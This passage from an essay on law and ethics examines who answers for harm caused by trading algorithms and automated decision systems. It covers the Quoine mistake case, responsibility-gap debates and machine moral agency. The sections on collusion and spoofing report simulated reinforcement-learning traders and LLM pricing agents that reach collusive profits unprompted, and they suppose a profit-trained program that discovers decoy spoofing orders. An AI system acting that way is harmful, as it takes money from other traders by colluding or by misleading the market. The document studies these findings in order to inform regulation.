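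Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority considered this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. It also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about a term of the contract.

Lord Mance dissented, asking what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2's e-mail showed that B2C2 had seen it. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Mance also objected that hardly anyone could meet the majority's test, because the programmer would have to foresee the particular breakdown or believe that *every* trade at the price he set must be a mistake. He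 would have let a court undo the trades unless this harmed outsiders who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. That limit could matter a great deal, because B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine stepped in.

The majority's test works well for a price that a person typed in, and it gives exchanges a reason to write clear rules for cancelling trades. But it relies on two features of Boonen's program: the same input always produced the same output, and a person had chosen each response. A trained neural network whose parameters no longer change can have the first feature without the second. Suppose B2C2 had used a network rewarded for profit, and it had learned to quote 10 bitcoin whenever orders were scarce. If the developers could truthfully say they didn't know it would do this, B2C2 would keep the money. The less they understood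 their model, the safer B2C2's claim would be. B2C2 would still fail the test if a manager had noticed the pattern before the trades and let the program keep running to profit from other people's mistakes. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own".

Mance's test applies more easily to learning systems because it concerns the trade, not how the price was set. But it needs an obvious benchmark. A price 250 times the market rate is clearly wrong, whereas a model that overcharges by 2 per cent all year may never make a trade that looks like an error.

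Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the outcome but thinks the courts should have considered more than the programmer's knowledge and intentions. Dhanoa proposes asking first who had assumed the risk, following the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, a party can bear the risk of a mistake if it knew its knowledge was limited but treated that knowledge as sufficient. This fairly describes a firm that trades with a model it can't predict. The approach is probably the most useful starting point for learning systems, since ignorance would no longer help the firm. It gives less guidance when both sides use such models, because then both have taken the risk.

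### A cartel that nobody formed

The trades on Quoine's exchange looked wrong, but programs can also harm other traders through prices that look normal. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error guided by rewards (reinforcement learning). The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

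In each round, two or more programs receive the true value of an asset and select how much to buy or sell. Some other participants trade at random, and some respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price based on the total of the informed and random orders, without seeing who placed them. Large orders from the informed programs push the price towards the true value, which reduces their profit per unit. They would all earn more if they all placed smaller orders.

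In a simplified example of the temptation, two traders know that an asset is worth £12 more than its current price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price for both by £1.

| Trader 1 buys | Trader 2 buys | Price rises by | Trader 1 earns | Trader 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | £8 | £16 | £16 |
| 3 | 3 | £6 | £18 | £18 |
| 4 | 3 | £7 | £20 | £15 |

The two competitors end up buying 4 units each, because at that point neither can do better by changing only its own order. In a cartel, they would buy 3 each, but either could then gain by secretly buying 4.

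The simulated programs had no such table of profits and no information about each other's orders. Each kept an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the last round's price and value and the new value. After each round the program updated the estimate for the order it had just placed:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + ρ × best *Q* in the next situation)

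In the main experiments α was 0.01, so if the old estimate was 340 and the latest round gave a value of 360, the new estimate was 340.2. The weight on the future, ρ, was 0.95. A program usually chose the order with the highest estimate, but early on it often tried others at random.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this led to collusive profits. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to punish heavy trading. A price far from the one expected from the last round's value was a sign that someone had traded heavily, and the programs responded by doing the same, which cut everyone's profits. In the example above, a trader who buys 4 units instead of 3 gains £2 once but then loses about £3.70 in discounted profit over two rounds of competition, so it is worse off overall.

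Punishment can't work when there is a lot of random trading, because an odd price then reveals little about what anyone did. The programs still made extra profits, this time through an error they shared. Random price swings affect the profit on large orders more. If the price moves by £5, the profit on 4 units changes by £20 and the profit on 3 units by £15. After a run of bad luck, a program's estimate for the large order is too low and it stops using that order, so no new results correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, it keeps using the order and later results correct the estimate. Over time the programs drop the large orders and trade cautiously, much as members of a cartel would. The researchers call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through this learning error "artificial stupidity".

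An investigator could test for punishment by pushing the price out of line and watching for retaliation, but cautious programs that share a learning error would not retaliate. A remedy for one problem could also encourage the other, because less random trading reduces the learning error but makes punishment more effective.

### Does it happen outside the simulation?

Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They used a deliberately simple learning method, and real trading firms may use others. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At a thousand rounds a second, that would take between about six hours and 19 months in a market whose basic conditions never change. A firm could train its programs this way in a simulator, but conditions in live markets don't stay fixed for that long.

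All the simulated traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers say helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary for it. Differences seem to matter because, in the example, a program that has learned without the error buys 4 units against the other's 3 and takes the larger profit, which gives the other firm a reason to improve its software. But in a further experiment, programs that could choose how sophisticated to be sometimes all settled on basic methods, although any one of them would have gained by upgrading alone. Firms that buy from the same supplier may also end up with similar programs without trying to.

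Language-model agents also give mixed results. In the 2026 pricing experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, only the "reasoning" models reached high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents built on GPT-4 reached high prices without being told to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A person writes those instructions, so there is at least one human choice to examine, even if that person never thought about collusion.

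### Laws that look for an agreement or an intention

American antitrust law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. These rules clearly covered the poster sellers on Amazon because they had an agreement. The simulated traders have no agreement, and each reacts to market prices, which competitors may lawfully do.

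Dou and colleagues cite a proposal, which the economist Joseph Harrington discussed in 2018, to define collusion as keeping prices high through reward and punishment. This definition would cover programs that retaliate but not programs that share a learning error, although those also profit at other traders' expense. A law against the result alone would cover both, but it could also catch a trader who places small orders just to limit her risk.

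Intent is also central to the American ban on *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Such orders mislead others about supply or demand. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of this crime, used two programs in 2011 that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price until someone filled the small one, and the programs then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

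Traders often cancel orders for good reasons, so prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended when he placed his. The programmer he had hired testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy". The trading records were consistent with this. On one exchange, other traders had filled about 36 per cent of his small orders but fewer than one in a thousand of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

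A program trained to make a profit might discover the same pattern even if nobody asked for a decoy. Its records could look just like Coscia's, but no programmer could testify about a plan. If managers noticed what it was doing and left it running, prosecutors could use that as evidence. If nobody noticed, the American definition of spoofing would be hard to apply, because it requires an intention that no person had.

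Other rules do not require proof of intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand, whatever the trader intended, though it allows a defence of legitimate reasons. The SEC could act against Knight Capital without showing bad intent, because brokers must have adequate risk controls. A duty to test trained programs for spoofing and collusion would work the same way. Breaching it would not make anyone guilty of fraud, which is right if nobody meant to deceive, but the duty would stop a firm from benefiting from its failure to check what its programs do.

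### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict and control a machine that keeps learning. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

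Critics reply that responsibility doesn't require such exact foresight. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground needn't know which child it will bite to be responsible for the bite. Releasing an unpredictable machine is also a choice that people can answer for. Daniel Tigard adds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that we hold people responsible in several ways, some of which remain when a machine is involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability, and the active duty to prevent harm. On their view, a company might owe the public an explanation even if none of its employees deserves blame.

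The critics are right about most of the cases described so far. Nobody intended the price of the fly book or Knight Capital's losses, but a price ceiling or a second check would have prevented them, and the people in charge could have known that. A real gap remains when a carefully tested system causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. Such gaps narrow as knowledge grows. Now that researchers have published simulations of collusion among trading programs, a large trading firm can hardly claim that nobody had thought of the possibility.

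When no one intended the result, blame may also fall on the wrong person. M. C. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, even if the operator had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

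In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had given one person the dull job of monitoring a car that rarely required intervention, and did too little to keep her attentive.

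### Can a company be to blame?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that blaming a company can be more than shorthand for blaming some of the people in it. Their best-known argument concerns votes. Suppose three directors have a policy of launching a trading program if and only if it is both well tested and likely to be profitable.

| | Well tested? | Profitable? | Launch? |
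|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and then applies its policy, it decides to launch the program, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A well-organised company can meet these requirements, and it can also receive a complaint, change its policy and pay compensation. The company's responsibility doesn't excuse a director who voted for something reckless.

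A group agent need not be conscious itself. But Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that a sceptic can reply that companies have conscious members, so consciousness may still play a part. Group agency also doesn't cover the simulated traders taken together, because they would belong to rival firms with no common procedure for making or revising a judgement, which means they are not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Hayles would count them as part of one cognitive assemblage, but an assemblage has no board that could receive a complaint.

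### Could the program be responsible?

Some philosophers rule out holding a program responsible because programs lack experience. As Semler reports, Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", after the imaginary zombies in philosophy that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. In Véliz's view, a moral agent must feel moved by reasons, and needs some sense of pleasure and pain to understand what its actions do to others. Kenneth Himma argues that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

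On Semler's account, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler argues that this takes four capacities, none of which depends on phenomenal consciousness, but that access consciousness is necessary.

*Action* requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich for that reason, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a pen for the whiteboard without feeling any want.

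We understand moral concepts such as pain partly through our own experience, but we also apply them to other people. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for an agent to know its obligations.

*Responsiveness to moral reasons* means noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason, and deciding differently when the reasons change. For example, someone dividing money between two people would change the shares if they learned that one had stolen from the other. Feelings often help people do this, but fear and self-interest also distort their judgment.

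*Moral understanding* is the ability to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. Véliz's objection is strongest here, because the people in Semler's examples have all felt something, even if they haven't had the particular experience. A man who has never been a refugee knows what it is to be afraid. Semler answers that such experience contributes less to moral understanding than we suppose. Ordinary sadness doesn't tell us what depression is like, and we understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of how its pain feels. But the octopus example is not decisive, because we know what it is for something to hurt even if we may not know what the octopus feels.

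Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness and calls this part of the argument somewhat speculative, but claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof. That modest conclusion seems fair, since anyone who insists that responsibility requires consciousness should be able to say what a being with moral understanding but no consciousness would be unable to do. Supporters of theories that base responsibility on emotions can answer this, and Semler accepts that they won't be persuaded.

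Semler does not claim that any existing system qualifies, and explicitly excludes cash machines and simple chatbots. The systems discussed here mostly fail on more basic grounds than consciousness. Deliveroo's ranking had no concept of a strike, let alone of a right to strike. X's recommender lowers the score of a post that users are likely to report, but it can't treat the harm the post might do as a reason. Language models are harder to judge, because they can discuss at length why a strike deserves protection. Semler doesn't think using a word correctly is enough for having the concept, so the models' fluency doesn't settle whether they have it.

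### A silent manager and a recorded program

Suppose a driver loses his work in one of two ways. In the first, a depot manager stops giving him shifts and refuses to say why. She is fully conscious and may have thought about it for days. In the second, a program suspends him, and its operator has stored the data, the software version and the rule, and can change the result.

The program's decision is easier to examine than the manager's, because the operator can rerun the program with a disputed complaint removed. A court can order the manager to testify, but she may lie or, like the shoppers with the stockings, be mistaken about her own reasons. If the program's rule is bad, correcting it also helps every other driver.

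Holding someone to account takes more than examining a decision, though. The manager can understand that the driver is demanding an answer from her, and she can suffer consequences if she refuses. The program can do neither, so the operator has to be answerable instead. If the operator must explain the decision, correct it and pay for the harm, the driver is probably better off with the recorded program than with the silent manager. If the operator can simply blame the system, the driver has a detailed record of how he lost his job but no one he can hold to account.

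Even when an operator is responsible, blaming the program itself would miss much of the point of blame. When the driver blames the manager, he expects her to see that she treated him badly. An engineer can make the program treat the next driver better by lowering the weight of a complaint in its formula, but the program still won't have recognised a wrong. A language model could add a well-written apology, but as far as anyone knows, there would be no remorse behind it, so the driver would have to base his trust on the changed rule.

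When a program causes harm, punishment can serve only some of its usual purposes. Switching the program off prevents further harm, as dismissing a manager would. A penalty during training can change what a program does, but this is an adjustment like any other. Fining the operator may deter it from using a bad program again. None of this satisfies people who think a wrongdoer deserves to suffer. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) calls this the *retribution gap*, and warns that people who want someone to punish may settle on a scapegoat.

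Semler's conscience-stricken zombie could admit that what it did was wrong, explain why, and offer to compensate the victim, all without feeling anything. A driver who mainly wants his wages back would be better off with that than with the manager's silence. If he wants whoever took away his work to feel sorry, only the manager could, though she might not.
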